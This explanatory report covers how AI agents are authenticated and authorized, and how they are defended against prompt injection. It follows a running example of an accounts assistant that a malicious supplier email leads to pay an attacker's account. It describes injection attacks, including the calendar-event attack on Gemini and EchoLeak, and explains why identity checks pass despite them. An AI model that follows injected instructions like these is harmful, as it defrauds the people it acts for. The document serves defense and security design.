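If the finance manager runs the assistant on her laptop, no cloud provider can identify the machine. SPIRE can instead use a certificate already on the laptop, a key in its security chip, or a join token, which is a one-time code that an administrator enters when installing the local service. A join token shows only that whoever installed the service had the code. For local agents, NIST recommends a hardened runtime or a sandbox (a closed-off area such as a tightly controlled container) to bring their protection closer to the cloud's.

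Customers' agents are harder still. A shop or bank has little or no control over the identity of an agent that a customer brings, and if the customer has given the agent a password, the business may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be tied to the user's identity, but the work is at an early stage.

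### Keeping credentials out of the context

The runtime should keep any credential it has away from the model. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes this an absolute requirement: the model "MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials". The draft, written for the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group, applies existing standards to agents. Its six authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Yaron Sheffer, who reviewed an earlier version in June, had asked for this rule, arguing that the model is the part of the agent most vulnerable to prompt injection.

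One way to follow the rule is with a broker, a separate program that stores credentials and attaches them to requests. When the model proposes a payment, the runtime sends the broker the amount and account number, but no payment credential. The broker checks the runtime's identity, attaches the credential for the payments service and forwards the request. It then returns the result without the credential, so the text that the model reads next contains no secret.

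Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, a 2025 blog post, compares this arrangement to a web browser. When someone is logged in to a site, the browser stores a session cookie and attaches it to each request, so the page does not need to handle the cookie directly. For years, though, a malicious page could make a visitor's browser send a request to another site with that site's cookie attached. A broker that attaches credentials to every well-formed request has the same flaw, which makes it another confused deputy.

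For that reason, Bu (2026) argues in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, a reply to Sheffer on the group's mailing list, that the component holding the credentials should also enforce a policy. It would accept only a narrow kind of request from the model and runtime, and could refuse a request on its own. The accounts assistant's broker might accept payment requests but reject any attempt to create a new user. A company can easily buy a product that keeps the key secret but doesn't limit how it is used.

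Some systems use a token vault instead. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram) describes a vault that keeps the refresh token, a long-lived credential used to get new access tokens. The vault gives the agent only a fresh access token with narrow permissions. An attacker who breaks into the runtime could still steal this access token, but it would soon expire and would allow only a few actions.

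Secrets can still enter the context by other routes, such as unprotected configuration files. NIST also warns that an agent may ask for a password through elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature that lets it ask a person for more information partway through a task. The protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

### Tokens tied to a key

Mutual TLS ties the certificate to a private key, but it protects only one connection at a time. Companies often put a proxy or gateway in front of their services. The encrypted connection from the runtime ends there, and the gateway opens a new one to the payments service. The payments service can then authenticate only the gateway directly, and has to trust it to pass on the assistant's identity.

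With DPoP, the runtime instead sends proof of possession with each request, as a short signed statement. The statement contains the request type, the destination address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The receiving service rejects proofs that are too old, and it can reject any whose identifier it has already seen. A thief who finds an old proof and its token in a log can use the proof only for the same type of request to the same address, and only until the proof is too old.

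WIMSE is developing a similar scheme for workload identities. Its Workload Proof Token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token it accompanies. It can also contain hashes of other tokens, which ties the proof to a particular transaction.

A DPoP proof does not cover the request body, where the accounts assistant would put the amount and the account number. WIMSE's scheme for signing web requests covers the body by signing a hash of it, so a proxy could not change the account number without breaking the signature. But the signature would still be valid if the assistant had taken the account number from an attacker's email.

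Some workload credentials have no such protection. The token form of SPIFFE's SVID, unlike the certificate form, is a bearer token. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) also allows bearer tokens where older systems cannot handle anything else. In those cases, a short lifetime has to be the main protection.

### How long a thief can use a token

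If a token lasts *L* minutes and is *a* minutes old when a thief obtains it, the thief can use it for *L* − *a* minutes, or not at all if *a* is greater than *L*. Suppose the accounts assistant receives a token at 9:00, the runtime writes it to a log, and a thief reads the log at 9:20. At the same moment, in a separate attack, a malicious email reaches the assistant and leads the model to pay a new account.

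| Credential issued at 9:00 | Thief who reads the log at 9:20 | Email that persuades the live agent at 9:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Can use it until the company replaces it | Payment goes through |
| 60-minute bearer token | Can use it for 40 minutes | Payment goes through |
| 5-minute bearer token | Cannot use it | Payment goes through |
| 60-minute token tied to a key the thief lacks | Cannot use it | Payment goes through |

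A short-lived token gives a thief much less time than a static key. If the company takes a month to notice that a static key was stolen, the thief can use it for that month. A five-minute token expires five minutes after it is issued, though a program that watched the log continuously could still use it before then. At one request a second, a thief who got the token halfway through its life could send 150 requests.

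The last column does not change, because the runtime renews its credential automatically. By 9:20 it has replaced the five-minute token several times and has a valid one ready for the fraudulent payment. Cutting the token's lifetime to one minute would make no difference, because the attacker's opportunity depends on how long the malicious text stays in the agent's context or memory.

Unmitigated Risk's post proposes giving an agent a new identity for every task, and its sample policy sets a 30-minute limit. This would stop the agent from carrying access over from one task to the next, but malicious text can still carry over. The post describes a demonstration in which researchers at Tel Aviv University placed instructions in a calendar event that Google's Gemini read, and Gemini later operated smart home devices when the user said an innocent word such as "thanks". If an agent's memory kept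 an instruction like that, the instruction would still be there when the agent began its next task under a new identity. The post also calls for isolation between sessions, which addresses this problem.

Short-lived credentials make it easier to shut down a misbehaving agent, because the company can stop renewing them. Kasselman and colleagues present this as an alternative to revoking credentials one by one. To cover the minutes before a credential expires, they suggest that services subscribe to alerts about ended sessions or increased risk and promptly stop accepting the affected tokens. However, an intruder who controls the host may be able to obtain new credentials as the old ones expire.

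Shorter token lifetimes make agents more dependent on the issuing server. If the server fails for half an hour, agents with new 60-minute tokens can keep working, but those with five-minute tokens stop within five minutes. In a comment on the Unmitigated Risk post, Mark Novak warns that giving large numbers of agents their own certified keys would turn the service that checks them into critical infrastructure. Salowey and colleagues recommend limited lifetimes and automatic renewal, but consider a new key for every request generally unnecessary and possibly impractical.

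### Drafts and deployments

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity and rated only one entry, WIMSE and SPIFFE together, as ready for production. They noted that it covers identity but not authorization.

SPIFFE already has working implementations, while WIMSE is still writing its specifications. WIMSE's charter, IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, explains that the effort is needed because organizations already combine OAuth, SPIFFE and signed tokens in different ways, which can cause incompatibility and security holes. IETF slides from July 2026 listed the credentials specification as being in last call, the final round of comments within the group. The aim was to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco.

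The working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption commits the group to working on the text but does not make it a standard. Other proposals include *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a Huawei draft on giving agents independent identities.

Sheffer's review supported the draft but found that it did not explain when a company needs OAuth as well as workload identity. If the accounts assistant calls a payments service in the same company on its own authority, the service could use the verified ID to decide whether to allow the call, without OAuth. OAuth becomes useful when the service must also check whom the assistant is acting for, or when the request crosses into another organization. Sheffer wanted the draft to set out these cases.

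The clearest signs of commercial use are in a related technique called workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges the credential from its own platform for one that an outside service accepts. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, links to documentation for this feature from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake. With OpenAI and Anthropic, federation can replace the static key that a runtime would otherwise use to call the model. HashiCorp has also added SPIFFE authentication to Vault, its widely used product for storing secrets. Customers can turn these features on, but their availability does not show how many companies run agents this way or whether those companies suffer fewer thefts. Justin Richer, who chairs the WIMSE group, remarked at the July meeting that the three implementations of federation differed.

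### Whether an agent is just a workload

The industry calls a piece of software running for some purpose a "workload". A draft by Pieter Kasselman and colleagues has a chapter titled "Agents are workloads". At the June meeting, Kasselman argued that AI is software and that people tend to invent new protocols for it unnecessarily. On this view, an agent needs an identifier and a short-lived credential, like any other program, and existing standards already provide both.

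People in the group have questioned this for some time. Asked at a July 2025 session what an agent was, Sheffer called the term ill defined and suggested that anything with 73 percent of the usual properties might count (IETF, *WIMSE Working Group Meeting*, 2025). According to IETF minutes from July 2026, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions, and another doubted that all agents were workloads. An agent might have only a client ID and a secret, with no platform to check facts about it.

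Sheffer's review raised a more practical objection, that workload identity suits software a company builds and runs itself. If the company rents an accounts assistant from a vendor, it may have little ability to check the vendor's machines, install credentials on them or decide when an identity should end. It would have to take the vendor's word for facts that SPIRE would otherwise check.

In *NIST and AI agents*, written for the password manager company 1Password, DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) say that reasoning distinguishes agents from other software. They argue that a fixed policy soon becomes outdated because an agent keeps working out what to do next. For example, an agent that deploys software starts with access to test systems and needs access to live systems once the tests pass. This is a good argument for changing the agent's permissions as it works, but a less convincing one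 for a new kind of identity, since the same agent is running before and after the tests.

A stronger objection, from DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, is that agent identity reduces to workload identity only under certain conditions, one of which is that each agent corresponds to exactly one workload. Companies often break that condition in three ways.

A company may run several copies of one agent. Solo.io, which sells networking software, explains in *Agent Identity and Access Management* that common Kubernetes setups base the SPIFFE ID on a service account, so every copy under that account receives the same ID. This works well for ordinary web services, whose copies are interchangeable. But if the company runs four copies of the accounts assistant and only one has read the malicious email, the payment log will not show which one paid, and blocking the ID will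 stop all four. Otsuka and colleagues credit workload identity with telling such copies apart, but it can do this only if the company sets it up to do so. Solo.io recommends adding an instance number to each ID, and Salowey and colleagues' architecture allows an identifier to refer to a single running instance. Solo.io leaves open how to write access rules for IDs that constantly appear and disappear. A rule for the part of the ID that all copies share might cover many cases.

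A company may also run several agents in one process. SPIRE looks up facts by process ID, so if one process runs both an assistant that pays invoices and one that answers suppliers' questions, SPIRE cannot tell them apart. Either one could use the certificate that allows payments. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described a similar problem with sub-agents, which a main agent creates to handle parts of a task. They use the main agent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the main agent. One participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Agents in a single process can do so by having the runtime sign with the same key for all of them. Running the agents in separate processes with separate user IDs would let SPIRE tell them apart, but would be slower and less convenient.

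Finally, one agent may work for several people. The finance manager and the head of purchasing might both give tasks to the same accounts assistant, in the same process, within the same minute. The manager is allowed to approve payments of any size and the head of purchasing only small ones, but the assistant presents the same certificate whichever of them it is acting for. Kalyanasundaram observes that workload identity by itself identifies the service better than it identifies the person the service is acting for. Kalyanasundaram would keep workload identity as a foundation and add a token that names both the agent and the person who delegated the task.

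## Delegated authority and the check on each tool call

A workload certificate shows the payments service which program is calling. The service still has to work out whom the accounts assistant is acting for, what that person has allowed, and whether this payment falls within it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the gap as two statements:

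AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Delegate(U, A, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

The crossed arrow means "does not imply". Authenticating agent A does not establish that its request q is permissible, nor does user U's delegation of a capability κ to A. In this model, a request consists of the agent's identity, the action with its arguments, the resource, the context, the applicable policy, a time and a one-time number. The certificate verifies only the agent's identity. In the invoice fraud, the attacker changes only one argument, the account number, and the rest of the request is legitimate.

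### Acting as the manager or for her

An agent that impersonates the finance manager appears to other services to be her, while an agent with delegated authority keeps its own identity and uses a token that identifies both itself and the manager. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, supports both arrangements. The issuer can restrict an impersonation token to certain actions, a few minutes or a single use, which makes it much safer than a shared password, but the service that receives it still can't tell the agent from the manager.

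The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems as one of the partners to research acquisitions, and that agents at some insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These accounts come from members of the AI identity group behind the response and do not name the firms, so they do not show how common the practice is. The group's main recommendation, like NIST's, is that agents have their own identities.

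Delegation lets the payments service treat the assistant differently from the manager, though it doesn't stop an injected instruction. The service might let the manager pay any account but let the assistant pay only suppliers already in the ledger. With an impersonation token, it could not apply the stricter rule, because both would appear as the manager.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

OAuth tokens come from an authorization server, which in this case the company runs. To get a delegation token for the accounts assistant, the runtime and the server go through these steps:

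1. The manager signs in, and the runtime receives a token that represents her. The token may include a field called `may_act`, which lists who is allowed to act for her.
2. The runtime sends the server the manager's token as the subject token and the assistant's own token as the actor token. It also names the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens. It can check `may_act` to see whether the assistant is allowed to act for the manager.
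4. The server issues a new token. Its `sub` (subject) field identifies the manager, and its `act` (actor) field identifies the assistant.
5. The runtime presents the new token to the payments service, which can base its decision on both names.

If the runtime sends only the manager's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when it sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. The server should also authenticate the runtime in step 2. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

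The exchange does not tie the new token closely to the old ones. Revoking the manager's original token may therefore leave the assistant's token valid until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on.

When one agent hands work to another, the server can record the chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. But the service may base its access decision only on the subject and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as informational only. A payments service that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a payment on the grounds that a less trusted agent handled the request earlier in the chain.

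Two individual proposals from 2026, neither of them an IETF working group document, try to improve on this. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, keeps the user and the original agent fixed throughout a transaction and records later agents in a separate field. Both drafts were set to expire in November, because IETF drafts expire within six months unless updated.

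### Limiting where a token works and what it allows

A token that works at every company service is dangerous if any one of them leaks it. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) lets the runtime name the service it intends to call, so the authorization server can write that service into the token's `aud` (audience) field. The payments service will then reject a token meant for the mail server. If a bearer token lists several services, any of them can use it to call the others, so Campbell and colleagues encourage requesting tokens for one service at a time.

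OAuth permissions are usually short labels called scopes, such as "email" or "profile". A scope that allows payments would not normally limit the amount or the recipient. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a structured field, `authorization_details`, that can specify the amount, payee's name and account number for a single bank transfer. The authorization server shows the user these details, asks for consent, and then passes them to the payments service. The two servers enforce the consent together.

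A payment may go through several internal services before any money moves, and a compromised service could change its details. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses this with a token that covers one transaction and lasts for minutes at most. A central token service signs the details that must stay constant, and each internal service must pass the token on unchanged. In the draft's example, the signed details are an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares and facts about the customer that the token service added.

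The transaction tokens specification is still a draft, although a fairly mature one. The OAuth working group's last call on an earlier version was due to end on 10 April (IETF, 2026), and the group published another revision in July.

A signature protects these details only after the token service signs them. If the model takes an attacker's account number from an email and the runtime puts it in the token request, the token service may sign it, and the number will then reach the payments service unchanged. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow the token service to compute details from its own information instead of copying them from the request, but they leave the rules for issuing tokens to each company.

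### A token for one invoice

Suppose the assistant is paying an invoice for €1,840 from a supplier called Merchant A. A simplified token that combines fields from these standards might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "accounts-assistant" },
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
  "exp": "Friday 09:05",
  "txn": "invoice-run-17-payment-3",
  "authorization_details": [{
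    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1840.00" },
    "creditorName": "Merchant A",
    "creditorAccount": "the account listed in the ledger"
  }]
}
```

An email now persuades the model to pay the same invoice to a new account.

| Field | What it establishes | Effect on the injected payment |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The manager's authority is behind the request | None |
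| `act` | The assistant is making the request | None, unless the service has stricter rules for the assistant |
| `aud` | Only the payments service should accept the token | None, since the payment goes to that service |
| `exp` | The token expires at 09:05 | None, if the assistant pays before then |
| `txn` | The token belongs to one transaction | Can prevent a second payment with the same token, but not the diversion of the first |
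| `instructedAmount` | The payment is for €1,840 | Limits the loss to €1,840 |
| `creditorAccount` | The money goes to the ledger account | Stops the payment |

The last row depends on two conditions. The account number has to come from the ledger or the manager, not from a model that has read the email. The payments service must also compare the number in the token with the number in the request and refuse the payment if they differ. A company could adopt every standard above and still leave out the account field, because the standards define how to express such a limit but do not require one.

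### The case for authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, make the broadest argument for giving agents explicit, verifiable authority. They want any service to be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the action. Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

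They argue partly that the service would gain information it otherwise lacks. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The agent cannot process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the text records and misses a specialist's video assessment. Had the portal known this, it could have asked for a human to review the video. They also argue that a verifiable grant would reduce legal disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's acts can bind a person if an outsider reasonably believed that the agent had permission. A delegation token would let the outsider check whether it did.

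South and colleagues consider a user's natural-language instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard on an agent. They separate the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use, such as files, accounts and tools. Tasks are hard to define precisely, but a company can list resources and have ordinary software enforce the list. If an attacker tricks the model through prompt injection, it still can't reach anything outside the list.

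Few people want to write formal access rules, so one proposal is to have a model translate the user's plain instructions into rules for the user to approve. The proposal acknowledges that this creates a new target, since an injected instruction could make the model produce rules broader than the user intended, and the user might overlook the difference in a long policy. Keeping the instructions that set permissions separate from the agent's other conversations would reduce the risk but not remove it. The proposal leaves testing the translation step to later work.

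A list of permitted resources would stop the accounts assistant from following an injected instruction to open the personnel files, but not one to pay the wrong account, because the payments service has to be on the list.

### A proposal for capability tokens

Many companies store permissions with the resource, as a list of who may use it. With a capability token, the agent instead carries a signed statement of what it may do. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (Accenture Labs, September 2026) propose using these tokens for agents that come and go too quickly for anyone to maintain lists. The paper contains no measurements.

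Each token specifies the agent, the person or agent that granted the authority, the service it is for, and limits such as a budget or expiry date. The service can also require proof of possession. An agent can pass on part of its authority in another token, but no step may widen the limits. The service checks the whole chain of tokens before it acts.

Their example is a holiday in Paris for two people from Los Angeles:

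1. The user gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a token with a budget of $5,000 and permission to delegate.
2. Atlas gives a flight agent, Skyway, a token to search for flights and hold seats worth up to $1,500. It gives other agents similar tokens for hotels, restaurants and local transport. None of them can pay yet.
3. Atlas presents the complete plan to the user.
4. If the user approves, Atlas revokes the tokens for holding reservations and issues new ones that allow payment of more precise amounts.
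5. The agents make the bookings. The user can stop everything at any point by revoking the token given to Atlas.

The keys and credentials stay in a wallet, which works much like a credential broker. An agent can ask it to prove something to a hotel or airline but cannot read the private keys. Subramanian and Sengupta argue that a key therefore cannot leak through the context. They note that a signed proof may still pass through the context on its way to the service, unless the wallet sends it directly, and that an attacker might get someone to change the wallet's rules through its user interface. They recommend confirming such changes on a separate channel.

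A service that checks tokens entirely offline cannot detect that the user has revoked one. Checking online takes longer, and the delay grows with the length of the delegation chain if the service has to verify every grant in it. Tokens that expire after about five minutes make some of these online checks unnecessary but need frequent renewal.

The rule that authority can only shrink is also sometimes hard to apply. Software can easily check that $1,500 is less than $5,000, but it is less clear whether permission to "change a booking" is narrower than permission to "make a booking". Subramanian and Sengupta note that the comparison depends on the domain, and Lodderstedt and colleagues found no standard way to compare two arbitrary sets of authorization details.

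The proposal protects keys well against injected instructions and limits the spending they can cause. A malicious hotel listing could still cause the hotel agent to hold a room at the attacker's hotel if the room was within budget. The main protection at that point is the user, who sees the plan before any payment.

### Why every identity check can pass

Delegation tokens make the authority behind a request much clearer, but an attacker can use that authority without breaking any of them:

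1. The attacker's instruction arrives in the mailbox that the assistant is supposed to read.
2. The assistant holds authority that the manager has given it.
3. The payment that the attacker wants lies within that authority.
4. The identity checks establish that the assistant is calling, that it acts for the manager, and that her grant covers the request.
5. All of this is true, so the checks pass.

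The first two conditions would be difficult to change, because the assistant would be useless if it couldn't read suppliers' emails and make payments. The third is easier to change, because the company can narrow the assistant's authority until it no longer covers the fraudulent payment. The company can also add a check that does not depend on that authority, such as asking the manager.

#### Narrower grants for each task

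The OpenID Foundation group recommends short-lived tokens limited to one task. Its members have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents. Replacing one of these with a token for Friday's invoice run would prevent an email arriving on Tuesday from triggering a payment that day. The new token would also block an injected instruction to create a user account or download the customer list.

But the attacker in this case wants the assistant to do its normal job with one detail changed. A grant to "pay this week's supplier invoices" covers the fraudulent payment unless it specifies the payees. If the runtime requests permissions after the model has read the email, the attacker can influence the request. If the company sets them beforehand, it may not yet know which invoices have arrived. The manager could read every invoice and write an exact grant for each, but then she would be doing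 much of the work she wanted to delegate.

#### Limits on payee and amount

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that the important thing to check in an agent's request is usually its parameters. A network rule that lets an agent reach the payments service does not determine which payments the agent may make. A policy gateway can check each payment by reading the amount and account number before it forwards the request.

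Limits on payment amounts reduce the loss. If the assistant makes 40 payments on a Friday and each can be up to €2,000, an attacker could still take up to €80,000. A budget for the whole run, like the one Atlas receives, would lower that maximum. Neither limit would stop an attacker from diverting the payment for a single invoice of ordinary size.

A list of approved accounts would stop the attack and is the strongest defense for the accounts assistant. But the assistant then can't pay a new supplier, or an existing one that has really changed banks, until someone updates the list. The list also needs protection from the assistant. If the assistant can edit supplier records, the attacker can email it instructions to change the account first and then pay the invoice.

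Many actions cannot be checked against a list of approved values, as a payment's account number can. For example, when the assistant writes to a supplier about a disputed invoice, a rule can restrict the recipient but cannot easily detect whether the message reveals too much. Some guardrails instead track where each piece of data came from, so they can block a payment to an account number taken from an email.

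The gateway also has to check the same request that the runtime carries out. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as an open problem, because proof that a policy allows a request does not prove that the agent executed that request. For a payment, the service that moves the money can solve much of this problem by comparing the approved request with the one it receives.

#### Human approval

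A manager who looks at the new account number and calls the supplier will probably catch the fraud. South and colleagues recommend asking the user about unusual or sensitive actions and applying fixed rules to routine ones. The user would decide on any action the rules neither allow nor forbid.

The main objection is consent fatigue, which NIST warns about and South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". The concern is plausible, but the research they cite is about security analysts who receive too many alerts, so it is only indirect evidence about people who supervise agents.

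Asking the manager less often would help, but then software has to select which requests to send her. If it sends too many, she goes back to approving everything, and if it sends too few, the fraudulent payment never reaches her. A change of bank account is a good reason to ask, because it happens rarely and software can easily detect it. Such a rule is harder to write for an agent whose work varies from day to day.

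If the model writes the summary in the request, the same email that misled the model may also affect what the manager reads. OAuth's structured details are a better basis because the authorization server can display the actual amount and account number. The new account number alone won't help her much, so a useful screen would show the ledger's number beside it for comparison.

### Actions that nobody can list in advance

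Several recent papers conclude that agents need more than identity. Oswal and Cadeddu write that workload identity is "necessary and not sufficient when the caller decides its own actions". A developer can read an ordinary service's code to find every request it might make. But an agent's model chooses tools and composes their parameters as it runs, so whoever writes the access policy cannot know in advance everything the agent will attempt.

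Oswal and Cadeddu work at Aurite AI, which sells a product based on this view. In their design, the agent must ask for authorization before every action, and the system refuses any action that no policy permits. The system records each refusal so that an operator can decide whether to define the action and allow it in future. An operator can also stop an agent before its credential expires by using a kill switch, which the system checks on every request.

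The paper acknowledges that each check adds delay, that every workload needs an extra helper program, and that the agents cannot act if the authorization system goes down. Most of the system is running in private pilots, but the paper does not evaluate how well it works.

The argument about unpredictable actions is sound, but it does not fully explain the invoice fraud. Paying a supplier is the accounts assistant's most predictable action, and the company will have defined and allowed it from the start. A system that refuses unknown actions would let the fraudulent payment through unless its rule for payments checked the account number. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, even though its programmers could have listed everything it did.

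Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández would go further and require cryptographic proof that each request satisfies the policy. They built a prototype of parts of this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent show that it meets a condition without revealing the private information behind it. Each proof would be specific to one request, so an attacker could not reuse it for a different payment. But if the policy only requires that payments stay under €2,000, the assistant can still produce a valid proof for a payment of €1,840 to the attacker's account.

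## Software guardrails against prompt injection

Identity checks and delegation tokens apply after the model has produced a request. Guardrails can act sooner, as the supplier's email enters the context or as the model responds to it. Developers train the model to ignore injected instructions, run software that detects or marks untrusted text, and write ordinary code that limits which actions the model's output can trigger.

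### Training the model to resist

A hardened model reads the same context as any other, malicious email included. The training changes which output it is likely to produce.

Google DeepMind (2025) described how it hardened Gemini. It used an automated attacker to generate injections aimed at sensitive information across a large set of realistic scenarios, then trained the model further on those scenarios to carry out the user's original request and ignore the embedded instruction. It reported a lower attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

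OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to carry out attacks. It learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender practice against each other, so the attacks get harder as the defender improves. OpenAI said it built the model because existing methods of red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, could not keep pace with its models. Those models also did so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer measure progress.

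Training a model to resist prompt injection requires no list of approved accounts, and the resistance applies across tasks. But it only makes a bad output less likely, and it may not extend to unfamiliar attacks. Edelman and colleagues found that training against misleading formatting gave no protection against misleading content. When the resistance fails, nothing raises an alarm, because the runtime receives a payment request that looks like the legitimate ones.

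The behavior developers want is also hard to specify, because some instructions in an email are legitimate, such as a supplier's request to quote a reference number with the payment. The model has to learn which requests fit the job the manager gave it, and training can only show it examples of this.

### Detecting and marking untrusted text

A detector is usually a second, smaller model that reads the email before the main model does. It scores how closely the text resembles an injection, and the runtime removes or holds back anything that scores above a threshold.

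The threshold involves a trade-off, because malicious emails are rare. Suppose the company receives 2,000 supplier emails a month and four are malicious. A detector that catches 95 percent of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones will flag about 24 emails, of which 20 are honest. Someone has to read them all, and some suppliers will be paid late. Raising the threshold reduces that work but lets more attacks through.

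A detector trained to find instructions may also miss a lie such as "Our bank details have changed," which gives the model no instruction. A detector that flagged every mention of bank details would flag most invoices.

Marking untrusted text, as the A2AS proposal does with tags, takes fewer resources, but how well it works depends on how much the marks influence the model's output.

Google combines several of these methods in Gemini. Besides the training, it lists content classifiers, which are detectors, and "security thought reinforcement", which reminds the model to keep to the user's task. It also removes suspicious web addresses, asks the user to confirm some actions, and notifies users about attacks it has dealt with. Google argues that the combination forces attackers to use methods that take more resources or are easier to spot.

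Removing web addresses closes one route by which data can leak, even if an injected prompt has misled the model. This matters because some attacks give a person no chance to object. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could expose data without any action by the user.

### Rules in code around the model

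A rule in code checks a tool call the agent proposes and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. The check is deterministic, meaning that the same call under the same conditions always gets the same result, so an attacker can't change the result through persuasion.

However, the rule can use only the facts available to it. A payment request contains an account number but normally doesn't record whether the model took that number from the ledger or from an email.

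#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from March 2025, separates planning from the reading of untrusted data and tracks where values came from. In an accounts assistant built on those two ideas, the Friday invoice run might go like this:

1. The runtime gives the manager's request to a planning model, which has not seen any of the emails.
2. The planning model writes out the steps. The assistant will fetch the unread invoices, find the supplier and amount in each, look up the supplier's account and pay what is due.
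3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. When it needs a fact from an email, it asks a second model that can read the email but cannot call tools.
4. The software labels each value with its source. The amount gets the label "supplier email", and an account number from the ledger gets the label "ledger".
5. Before each payment, a rule checks the labels. The account number must come from the ledger or from the manager.
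6. If the label is wrong, the software stops the payment or asks the manager.

Suppose an email contains injected instructions to pay a new account and to send the customer list to an outside address. The list isn't sent, because the plan has no step that sends it and the planning model never reads the email. The payment instruction may cause the reading model to return the attacker's account number as the supplier's, but that number still carries the label "supplier email", so the rule blocks the payment.

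This protection is stronger than what a well-trained model offers, because it works even if the model follows injected instructions. It requires correct labels, a sound rule and software that the attacker has not altered.

It also has limits. The amount has to come from the email, so the rule must accept an amount with that label. A false invoice for €2,400 instead of €1,840 would therefore pass unless another rule compared it with the purchase order. An attacker can influence any choice that the plan bases on an email, such as whether to treat an invoice as urgent. A plan written in advance cannot cover every situation. If a supplier writes that the correct invoice is on its website, the assistant has no step for fetching it. Letting the planner read the email and revise the plan would solve that problem but expose the planner to the attacker's text.

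#### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, from May 2025, uses information-flow control, a decades-old method for keeping secret data separate from public data. Each piece of data has one label for how far the system can trust it and another for who may see it. A result computed from several pieces takes on their restrictions. A company using it could then refuse any payment that depends on untrusted text, and separately refuse to send salary data to a supplier. The second rule covers leaks, which a check on the source of an account number would miss.

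Progent, from April 2025, checks every tool call against a developer's rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. This resembles the policy gateway that Oswal and Cadeddu describe. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than a separate planner because the agent can keep working as before. But a rule that checks only arguments cannot detect that an account number came from an email, and it needs a list of approved accounts to compare the number with.

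### Which guardrails need to know the caller

Trained resistance and detectors do not depend on the user's identity. A detector gives the supplier's email the same score whether the assistant is working for the finance manager or the head of purchasing. A hardened model must distinguish its user's text from other text, but it doesn't need to identify the user.

A separate planner depends much more on identity, because it trusts one request and builds everything else on it. Its protection against malicious emails therefore depends on an ordinary login. If an intruder takes over the manager's session and asks for a payment to a new account, the planner will plan that payment and the account number will be labeled "manager", so the payment will pass every rule about sources.

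Some rules about tool calls apply to everyone, such as "Pay only accounts in the ledger." Others, such as "The head of purchasing may approve only small payments," require the software to know whom the assistant is acting for, and a delegation token can provide that information. FIDES labels data with who may see it, so it also needs to identify recipients reliably.

### Attack success rates in 2026

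Developers and outside companies now publish injection results for most leading models, though the tests differ a good deal.

VentureBeat took its figures from the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The card reports results by setting and number of attempts. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding result from the June card for Claude Fable 5, from a test where attackers adapted to the model over 200 attempts per scenario.

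OpenAI reports direct and indirect injection separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update on three GPT-5.6 models, while Cross covers the October results for GPT-6 Sol.

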